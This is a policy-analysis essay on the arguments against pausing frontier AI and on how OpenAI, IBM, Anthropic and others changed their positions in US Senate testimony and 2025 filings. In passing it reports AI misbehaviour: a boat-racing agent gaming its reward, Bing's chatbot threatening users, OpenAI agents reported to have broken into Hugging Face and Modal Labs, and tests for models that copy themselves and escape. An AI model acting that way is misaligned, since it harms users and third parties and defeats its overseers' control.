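In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the premise of the race argument to argue against racing. They reason that if superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Rivals would also have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, and the few people in charge of the system could overturn their own democracy. They conclude that governments face what they call a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it believed that the other would.

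How much trust this takes depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, A should pause only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will. Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, a joint race at 1, racing alone at 2 and restraint alone at 0, which lowers the threshold to 11 per cent. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" therefore depends on how bad they think a race would be. They also say that racing is rational for a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and that thinks the two outcomes equally bad.

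*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability in this model, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that hurts everyone. It assumes that governments care only about relative power, which makes the prisoner's dilemma unavoidable.

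*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the risk of a disaster that would hit both countries, and gives racing a 15 per cent chance of causing it. If the disaster is severe enough, both countries pause voluntarily. If it is less severe and the two are nearly level, both race. In between, either they need to trust each other to pause, or the leader pauses and the country behind takes the opportunity to race. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the calls for a pause and a prohibition, yet they concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

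The best evidence since 2023 concerns the size of the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri infers that speed gives no lasting advantage and isn't worth giving up safety rules for. The figure is good evidence against promises of permanent dominance, but it also helps the opponents of a pause, because a country with a small lead can lose it quickly. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is also strongest when competitors are nearly equal.

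Whether the United States could pause alone for six months without losing its lead seems to depend mainly on how many chips China has. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up would take that long because the rival gets about four fifths of its early progress by copying, and has less left to copy as it gets closer. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not measurements, but they imply that the United States would still be ahead after a six-month pause if China were short of chips, and would have fallen behind if China had plenty.

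That makes the race argument a better case for export controls than for lax rules at home. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the real risk to the American lead was filling Chinese data centres with American chips, rather than one state law that covered only the largest companies. He later compared allowing exports of advanced Nvidia chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The journalist Derek Thompson put this remark to Jack Clark in an interview.

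By then, though, people were using the race argument against almost any rule. Sacks said in August 2026 that an approval agency would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that China's existing laws on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content were already stricter than American ones. An agency that held up every new model for months could erase a lead of a few months, but the race argument has little force against a duty to publish a safety plan, which takes almost no time away from training.

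### Stored computing power

OpenAI gave a version of the second argument in February 2023, in the statement where it discussed limiting the growth of computing power "at some point". The company wrote that many of its staff thought it safest for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that developers could use for larger models but have not yet used. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips, the first model after the pause would be much larger than the last one before it, and nobody would have experience with the sizes in between.

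The table shows how large the jump would be if the largest training run grew fourfold a year, doubling every six months, in step with the stock of chips. It sets the largest run at the start to 1 and assumes a six-month pause, after which chip buying returns to its old rate.

| | No pause | Pause, chip buying continues | Pause, chip stock grows at half speed | Pause, chip buying stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
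| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last day of the pause | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First run after the pause | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| After a year | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |

(Half speed here means a doubling every year.)

If developers keep buying chips during a pause, the largest training run doubles in one step when it ends, but only to the size it would have reached anyway. If they buy chips more slowly, the jump is smaller and the delay is lasting. If they stop buying, there is no jump. The risk of a jump is a weak objection to a six-month pause, since Heim and Koessler found that improvements made after the main training run can be worth much more than one doubling of computation. Governments could also require developers to resume in small steps.

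Better algorithms complicate this calculation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 per cent a year. If algorithms kept improving even fourfold a year during the pause, the first run after it would be equivalent to one four times as large, rather than twice as large. Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers test their ideas on large runs and increasingly use the strongest models to help them. The first model after the pause would then be less capable than the one the company would have had without it.

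The objection gets much stronger as a pause gets longer. At the same growth rate, chips bought during a two-year pause would allow a sixteenfold jump, and a five-year pause would allow a thousandfold one. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

Gan, who also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, finds a danger that comes earlier, during the pause. The more chips a country has stored, the faster it can overtake if it cheats. In Gan's example, a rival that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7. As the pause goes on, the other side has less time to notice and respond, so it must monitor more closely. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half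 as much, but it would never begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

A pause would also give safety research time to advance, which the overhang argument leaves out. In Gan's model, safety research continues while training stops, and six months of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard from every later model by about 40 per cent. Gan chose the rate to fit someone else's scenario, so the percentage is not evidence. But Gan is right to compare a jump made with better safety methods to gradual growth without them, and the jump may be less dangerous.

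Frontier developers did not act as if they were worried about stored chips. OpenAI had given overhang as a reason for moving early, but by September 2025 Altman, its chief executive, wanted to add a gigawatt of infrastructure every week.

### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

Andreessen described AI as "math and code", the easiest material in the world to come by. He noted that free courses taught people how to build it and that open-source versions were multiplying quickly. He argued that stopping it would require a world government to monitor every computer and send "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" to seize unauthorized chips, and that this would destroy the society it was supposed to protect. OpenAI's founders had made the same point more calmly two weeks earlier, in their remark about a global surveillance regime.

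This argument is convincing against a ban on all AI, which neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement asked for. A pause limited to the largest training runs would involve very few organisations. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found high barriers to entering the market for the most capable models, because computing power, data and skilled staff are scarce and expensive. Inspectors would need to monitor only large data centres, not personal computers.

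Andreessen's claim also fits badly with his hopes of beating China. If AI spreads like air, as he wrote, no country can keep it to itself for long or achieve "absolute global dominance". The United States might be able to stay ahead because frontier models need rare chips and huge budgets, but governments could then inspect those chips and budgets.

Ball takes a more careful position. He accepts that nobody can control all AI development, but he notes that few firms build frontier models, so governments can keep track of them without much new state capacity, and he hopes for "a modicum of order". He estimates that any capability costs about a tenth as much after twelve months. A pause at the frontier would therefore become harder to enforce each year, as more companies became able to reach the level where the leaders had stopped. Ball also warns that computation is a poor trigger for regulation,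 and he would rather regulate the firms than the models. Many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but got much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

Verification between states is harder, because a foreign government can deny access. Katzke and Futerman think that satellites could spot the very large data centres that a superintelligence project would need as they are being built, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could cover much of the rest. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread one training run over many small sites, or needed far less computation. They also discuss a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in older arms treaties. Inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets,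 so governments often refuse it. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be mild for superintelligence, because they think it would be separate from civilian AI. That is doubtful, since companies train commercial models and their most advanced ones on the same kinds of chips, often in the same data centres.

Nobody had tested these verification methods between countries by the end of 2025. In 2023, opponents could accurately have said that no means of verifying a pause existed. Many claimed that none could exist, but they did not show this, and few proposed building one.

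### How much evidence is enough

Andreessen called the fear of extinction unscientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He wrote that because AI is not alive, it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as only code when discussing its dangers but as infinitely patient and compassionate when discussing its benefits.

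The claim about goals was already weak in 2023. In 2016 Amodei and Clark, then both at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. It never finished the race, because it found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets for points indefinitely, crashing and catching fire as it went. The program pursued an aim that its makers had not intended, although it was not alive and wished no one harm. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) used the boat to argue that today's language models still have the same problem, and said that his policy views did not depend on whether they are conscious.

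Others made the argument more carefully. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who had criticised the pause letter, argued that probabilities of catastrophe from advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani proposed that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence for it should be. By that standard, a compulsory halt to training needs very strong evidence, which nobody had in March 2023.

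Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for proof favours action on harms that are familiar and easy to measure, because the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and those that have never happened leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger's nine flights without disaster helped engineers to discount the warnings before its tenth launch, in which it was destroyed.

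They also compare the demand for more evidence with the tactics of older industries. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor testifying to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990, and members of Congress objecting to a California AI bill in 2024. They also report that five of the seventeen researchers in Bommasani's group had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose. The comparison shows that industries can abuse this argument, but not that the argument is wrong about AI. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking kills, but there was no equivalent evidence for extinction from AI.

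Casper and colleagues used their critique to argue for 15 regulatory goals aimed at producing evidence, not for a pause. They reasoned that when evidence is lacking, companies should have to look for it and report what they find. Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting and testing, though it gave regulators no particular role, so the two groups disagreed less than their language suggests. Although the shortage of evidence was a good reason to hesitate over a compulsory halt in 2023, it was a bad reason to oppose rules that would have produced more evidence.

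Some of Andreessen's questions got answers in 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios. OpenAI rated an unreleased model as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework, which is at least one company's definition of a danger zone. These events refute the idea that AI systems can only do what their owners intend, though they do not demonstrate a risk of extinction.

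### Who gains from the warnings

Andreessen borrowed his most influential argument from economists' accounts of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" supported it because they sold illegal drink. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel that protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to restrain the largest American banks but left them larger. However, several of those banks had grown by buying failing rivals two years before the act passed. He was still making the comparison in July, on a podcast that Fortune (2023) noted his firm sponsored.

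Andreessen admitted that identifying motives was not enough and that the Baptists might be right. His own motives are open to the same question. His plan would let large companies and start-ups build as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers at all to open-source AI, and his firm invests in companies that would benefit. (Open-weight models raised a separate argument about liability, which belongs with the fight over California's bill in 2024.)

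Two years later, Sacks made the charge from the White House. On 13 October 2025 Clark published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley, in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real. The next day Sacks, replying to a post by Clark, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

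The speech is poor evidence for the charge. Clark asked the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products for harm to children and users' mental health, and publish what they knew about misaligned systems. He did not propose a licence or any other requirement that new companies would have to meet before competing.

In a more specific reply on 21 October, Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the start-up exemption in California's Senate Bill 53, which the company had supported. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so it spared almost every start-up but applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers. A law with this exemption does little to keep new companies out of the market, though it might still hinder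 a mid-sized rival as its revenue approached the limit.

Sacks would have had a better case against licensing, which Altman proposed in May 2023. The paperwork for a licence costs roughly the same for a company of fifty people as for one of five thousand, so it is a far greater burden on the small one. OpenAI's founders wanted to exempt projects below a high capability threshold, but a start-up that hoped to compete at the frontier would have had to exceed it.

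The leading companies mostly did not welcome strict rules when legislators drafted them, which suggests that they did not mainly want regulation as a shield. Several of the largest developers opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, although it covered only very expensive models. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google framed their advice to the Trump administration around competition, and OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri concludes that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and use talk of national security to get it. Keeping rules away is also a way for an industry to shape policy for its own benefit, but Andreessen's theory does not cover it.

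Having no rules would not guarantee competition either. Vipra and Korinek explain that a frontier model costs a great deal to train but very little to run for one more customer, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost, and the market tends towards monopoly even without regulation. They list regulatory capture among the possible results of that concentration. Strong companies can bend rules in their favour, which is a reason to write the rules carefully and watch the companies, but that risk exists whether or not anyone warns about extinction.

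The charge of regulatory capture became more plausible in 2026. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* described plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all published within five weeks. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, and Altman wanted an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, and start-ups and open-source developers mostly do not. In August, after Sacks had repeated the charge on a podcast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed the frontier companies while favouring smaller ones, and that the effect depended on what a regulation contained. Sacks then predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Amodei is right that the content matters,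 so outsiders have to judge each proposal by its exemptions and costs.

Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor had also been suspicious of these warnings. They thought that talk of future catastrophe made the companies' products seem more impressive and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They feared that the warnings would bring the wrong kind of regulation, whereas Andreessen feared too much of it. The three critics had a point about the laws that followed, because a rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations does nothing about a small program that screens job applicants unfairly.

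Present harms might not have got more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction, because many of those who dismissed distant risks dismissed nearer ones too. Andreessen denied that AI would cause mass unemployment or worsen inequality. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who said that there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination", and thought that policy on it was a solution in search of a problem. Clark's speech, which Sacks called fear-mongering, raised concerns about employment and child safety as well as misaligned systems.

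### Which arguments gained ground by the end of 2025

The race argument gained the most influence. In 2023 a few investors and former executives raised it. By 2025 Vice President JD Vance was telling a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and supporters of the proposed ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose to China without it. The other main argument for the ban, the cost of complying with fifty different sets of state rules, had little to do with a pause. The argument that regulation favors incumbents also gained influence. A venture capitalist had made it in an essay, and the president's own adviser later made it too.

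The case against enforcement became less prominent, largely because no major government was proposing a pause that would have needed enforcing. Ball wrote in April 2025 that totalitarian control of AI was "not an option on the table". While the companies competed to build the largest data centres, they stopped citing stored computing power in their public arguments against slowing down.

The thin-evidence argument was most successful in September 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and so provides some of the evidence he had found missing. The race argument persisted even after the companies changed their position. When their own staff asked in July 2026 for the means to slow down, Axios still listed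 the fear of losing the lead to China among the main obstacles.

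## Testimony and written submissions to the US government

Testimony and written comments go to officials who can make law. Unlike chief executives' public essays, they usually answer a set question, which makes it easier to compare what a company wanted in 2023 with what it wanted in 2025. OpenAI's answers changed sharply. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models, but in May 2025 he told a different Senate committee that a heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous.

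### The licensing proposal of May 2023

The hearing of 16 May 2023 opened with remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that cloned the voice of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Altman then testified under oath with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

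In his opening statement, before senators had asked any questions, Altman suggested combining licences with compulsory tests for models above a threshold of capability. He gave details when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if given the power. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would enforce safety standards built around tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Models would have to pass these tests before release, and experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

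Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold would lie. Altman thought the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, though legislators would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of abilities, such as changing people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Biden's executive order, five months later, used the amount of computation.

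He also qualified the proposal. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as developers approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he said might take a long time. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman answered that it might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else moved faster. This became his main argument in 2025, but in 2023 he presented it as a risk to keep in mind when designing the agency. He added that rules a company like OpenAI could handle might crush a smaller one, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

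The proposal would have affected OpenAI little at first. It exempted existing models, and Altman said the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a government review during those months might not have delayed the release. Still, he agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should be able to withdraw a developer's licence, which would give the regulator a great deal of power. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, doubted that a new agency would be enough. He said Congress could create ten of them, but companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

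### IBM's case for regulating uses

IBM wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, an approach Montgomery called "precision regulation." The law would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. The same model would therefore face much heavier duties when screening job applicants than when writing jokes. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine, and companies would have to assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public.

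Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an agency for AI, and she replied, "I don't think so." He found this hard to believe, given that she called the technology transformative. She later told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators already had authority over areas such as elections and consumer protection, and that she did not want to delay action on present harms while Congress built a new agency. Coons answered that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery's position softened as the morning went on. She allowed that some tools might need a licence, and she answered "Oh, absolutely" when Senator Cory Booker asked if she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

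Hirono identified the main weakness in IBM's approach. A law that classifies AI systems by their use has trouble with a system that has no fixed use, since a user can ask it for a joke or for help with election fraud. Such a law works well for a bank or hospital, which knows why it bought a system and can tell a regulator. It does much less about someone who wants help with a biological weapon and would not declare it. Altman's proposal had the opposite strengths and weaknesses because it depended on what a model could do rather than how people used it.

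Each proposal also suited the company that made it. IBM sold AI to businesses and had no consumer chatbot, while OpenAI led in developing the most advanced models, for which newcomers would find it hardest to get a licence. Montgomery said IBM had been asking for precision regulation for years, which suggests that its proposal was not a reaction to ChatGPT.

### Six hearings and three recurring ideas

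The subcommittee held five more hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified at its second hearing on AI, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had signed the pause letter. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, testified at the third. The other three covered journalism, election deepfakes and the perspectives of industry insiders.

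Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six together, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded each statement, in passages of around three lines, to find ideas about AI that industry witnesses often voiced and senators shared.

The first of three prominent ideas was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of tools that might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, and admitted that current systems could not do so. Russell, a critic of the industry's pace, put the cash value of AGI at 14 quadrillion dollars or more. Leach argues that promises like these make present harms seem worth accepting, and that senators tended to drop the caveats.

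The second idea is that nobody can stop AI. Dally told the subcommittee that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. At the second hearing, Blumenthal said of the open letter that some experts wanted a pause, but "I don't think it's going to happen", because the industry was in a gold rush.

Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies build American values into their systems and so serve the country by staying ahead. Dally wanted Congress to weigh security and misuse against preserving the American lead. Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake detection company, contrasted America's market-driven approach to regulation with China's state-driven and Europe's rights-driven approaches, and warned against copying China.

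Leach points out that the second and third ideas are hard to reconcile. If nothing can stop AI, there is little reason to fear that a few rules would. A defender could reply that rules only affect which country builds it first, which repeats the race argument.

Leach coded the hearings alone and from an openly critical standpoint, describing AI as a marketing term and taking a framework from two theorists of hidden power. Leach does not report how often each idea occurred, so the paper shows that these ideas were present but not how far they dominated. The figures are also inconsistent, since Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 and then says that industry supplied ten of sixteen. Part of the difficulty is that the paper's table lists Marcus and Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, although both were warning about what the companies were doing.

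The transcript of the first hearing also casts doubt on Leach's account, in which industry supplied the three ideas and senators took them up. Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken, and Booker used the image of the genie at the same hearing, two hearings before Dally did. Senators may have picked up such phrases in private meetings with the companies, or the phrases may have been common among people reading about AI that spring. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the companies' power, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's proposal for a licence that the government could revoke.

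Blumenthal's remark about the pause ruled out one of the letter's demands, but he was still pursuing the other, regulation. He compared the industry to a gold rush with too few law officers, which is an argument for passing laws. Leach instead reads the remark as showing that a senator had given up on slowing the technology because he thought it inevitable.

### The Commerce Committee hearing of May 2025

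Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing was to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed innovation and secure American dominance. The other witnesses were Smith, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out data centres. Unlike in 2023, when Marcus testified, the witnesses included no outside critic. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

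The day's best-known exchange was narrower than many summaries suggest. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, had just attacked California's Senate Bill 1047 as a "DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He then asked how much it would harm America's chances of winning the race to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, printed the exchange in full but summarised it as a rejection of any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked only about government approval, which he described in terms that few people would defend.

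Altman's explanation was mostly about the computing power, algorithms and data that a good model needs. He said American companies would fall behind if rules restricted the data they could train on or if the country could not build chips and data centres. He gave his clearest evidence about approval later, in reply to Senator Eric Schmitt. He said OpenAI had an in-house joke that each great new product was "not available in the EU", because a model had to go through a long process there first. He found it painful for Europeans to be some number of months behind. He did not name the law responsible. Senator Cynthia Lummis blamed the same problem on the EU's general privacy law, which can delay a product without requiring anyone to license the model.

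Altman still supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz, who said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but could easily go too far, and he had become more afraid of that "as I've learned more about how the world works." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk.

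| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence | A heavy-handed process of prior approval would be disastrous |
| Standards | A model should have to pass government safety tests before release | Industry should work out the standards first, and government may then adopt them |
| Outside checks | The law should require independent audits | Outside testing is valuable (in reply to a question about voluntary evaluations) |
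| Creative work | Creators deserve control over how others use their work | American companies could fall behind if rules on training data are uncompetitive |

The other witnesses went along with Altman on pre-approval but differed from him on standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to set AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith later argued that the United States had lost influence over privacy because it had passed no national law and American firms now followed Europe's. He said it could not shape the world's AI rules by doing nothing. He opposed pre-approval requirements, "including at state levels", but also spoke of letting the federal government lead on product safety and reviews before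 release. It is not clear whether he meant reviews that could block a product.

State law received more attention in 2025 than it had in 2023, when Marcus worried that companies might have to train separate models for Missouri and California. Altman told Lummis that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be "quite bad", and that one light federal framework would be fine. Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation. Altman said he was not sure what a "learning period" meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach. The Senate voted on such a moratorium less than two months later.

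Much of the hearing was about the supply of energy and chips rather than rules for AI. Altman expected the cost of AI to eventually converge on the cost of energy, and wanted more power stations and faster permits. Smith complained that a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months, while Microsoft could get state and local permits in six to nine. All four witnesses wanted to replace a Biden administration rule that capped how many advanced chips many countries could buy. Altman preferred "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", by which he meant getting the world to use American chips and services while keeping the training of the most important models in the US. Smith wanted to drop the caps but keep security conditions on the data centres that received the chips.

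### What the companies wrote in 2025

A chairman's leading questions influence written filings less than testimony, but the agency that requests the filings still chooses the subject. In 2023 the Commerce Department asked for comments on AI accountability. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered as part of an effort to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. A company that answered both requests had good reason to emphasize different points in each.

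By the deadline in March 2025 the White House had received 10,068 comments. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of them, including 16 from large technology firms, four from venture investors and 11 from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all the comments by type of sender and by six outlooks on AI, assigning each comment up to two outlooks. These ranged from that of the "accelerationist", who favours speed and sees regulation as a barrier, to that of the "safety advocate", who gives priority to catastrophic risks.

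A study of the industry's comments found that the private sector broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation but was "far from monolithic". OpenAI, Meta and Amazon pressed for speed, and the venture firms pressed harder. Older suppliers of business software, such as Microsoft and IBM, talked more about trust and documentation, because their customers will not adopt systems they distrust. The comments contained little advocacy for safety, with Anthropic's the notable exception.

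The table lists the main requests that Carvão and colleagues quote or describe from six of the submissions. A dash means that they report nothing on the point, though the filing itself may have covered it.

| | Rules and tests for models | State laws | Exports, security and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fewer "layers of laws and bureaucracy" | Federal pre-emption | Both open and closed models, to keep the world building on American technology |
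| Anthropic | Compulsory tests if evidence shows critical national security risks | — | Stronger controls on chips and on some model weights; power for training clusters of about five gigawatts by 2027 |
| Google | Rules in proportion to each use; technical reports that keep trade secrets | Pre-emption of laws on frontier models | — |
| Meta | Deregulation, in the name of national growth | Federal pre-emption | No export controls on open-weight models |
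| Microsoft | Voluntary risk frameworks; proper funding for NIST | — | More AI in defence and intelligence agencies; over $50 billion of its own investment in 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Punishment for harmful uses, and no precautionary duties on developers | Federal leadership, because the market is national | — |

None of the six asks for licensing in these passages. Anthropic came closest to what Altman had wanted in 2023. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and to improve the government's own ability to evaluate powerful models. It also warned that the theft of a single frontier model could undo the effect of export controls, and asked for agreements with countries where chip smuggling was likely. Anthropic based all of this on national security, the argument most likely to persuade the White House at the time, but its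 request for compulsory testing went against the general mood.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that complicated rules about the mathematics an engineer uses would burden start-ups and would not change whether a criminal is liable for fraud committed with AI. That is true of fraud, which the law can punish afterwards, but it is a poor answer to the harms the licensing proposal was about, which are so large that punishment afterwards would be little use. Meta thought that export controls on open model weights would only help China, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain weights.

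Supporters of pre-emption also had different motives. Carvão and colleagues think the large companies wanted one set of rules so they could operate at scale, while the venture firms wanted to spare start-ups the cost of entering a market with fifty sets of rules. Most of the filings that called for pre-emption also called for light-touch regulation.

IBM's position also changed, though less than OpenAI's. In 2023 Montgomery said the law should require impact assessments for high-risk uses. According to Carvão and colleagues, the company's 2025 filing favoured voluntary assessments over compulsory third-party audits. IBM still wanted rules to focus on how AI is used, and now also wanted a clear division of duties between firms that develop models and firms that deploy them.

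The close reading in the Harvard study is more convincing than the automatic sorting. Before using Gemini for everything, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the two agreed on about 85 per cent of the outlooks. Two models can agree and both be wrong, and the paper reports no test against a sample that people had labelled independently. The researchers also instructed the model to classify talk of American leadership in international competition as the view of a "national security hawk", so it was bound to find many of them. The study places IBM among the advocates of responsible AI, and Carvão is a former IBM executive.

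A more important limitation for the debate about slowing down is that the six outlooks did not include the view that AI development should stop or go more slowly. The researchers discarded 485 comments as off-topic, vague or unserious, including one that called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. Another 463, all from what they called civil society, did not get a valid second label. These were mostly hostile to the direction of AI. Many described training on copyrighted work as theft, and some wanted development halted. These comments far outnumbered the 265 from all the technology and venture firms together, but they contained few detailed proposals that an official could put into a plan.

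### Why the answers changed

The easiest explanation for Altman's change of position on licensing is political. thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed completely in two years. The transcripts of the two hearings partly support this. In 2023 Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, and Altman agreed that they should. In 2025 Cruz asked how much harm prior approval would do, and Altman agreed that it would be harmful. But he had proposed licensing in 2023 before anyone asked him to, so he was not simply agreeing with whatever senators said.

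The change of administration also does not fully explain the retreat from regulation. It made it safer to oppose regulation openly, and probably risky to support it, but Anthropic still asked the same White House for compulsory testing, and three of the four witnesses who testified before Cruz supported a role for NIST that Altman thought unnecessary. The retreat had also begun under Biden, when there was already opposition to Senate Bill 1047 among the largest developers.

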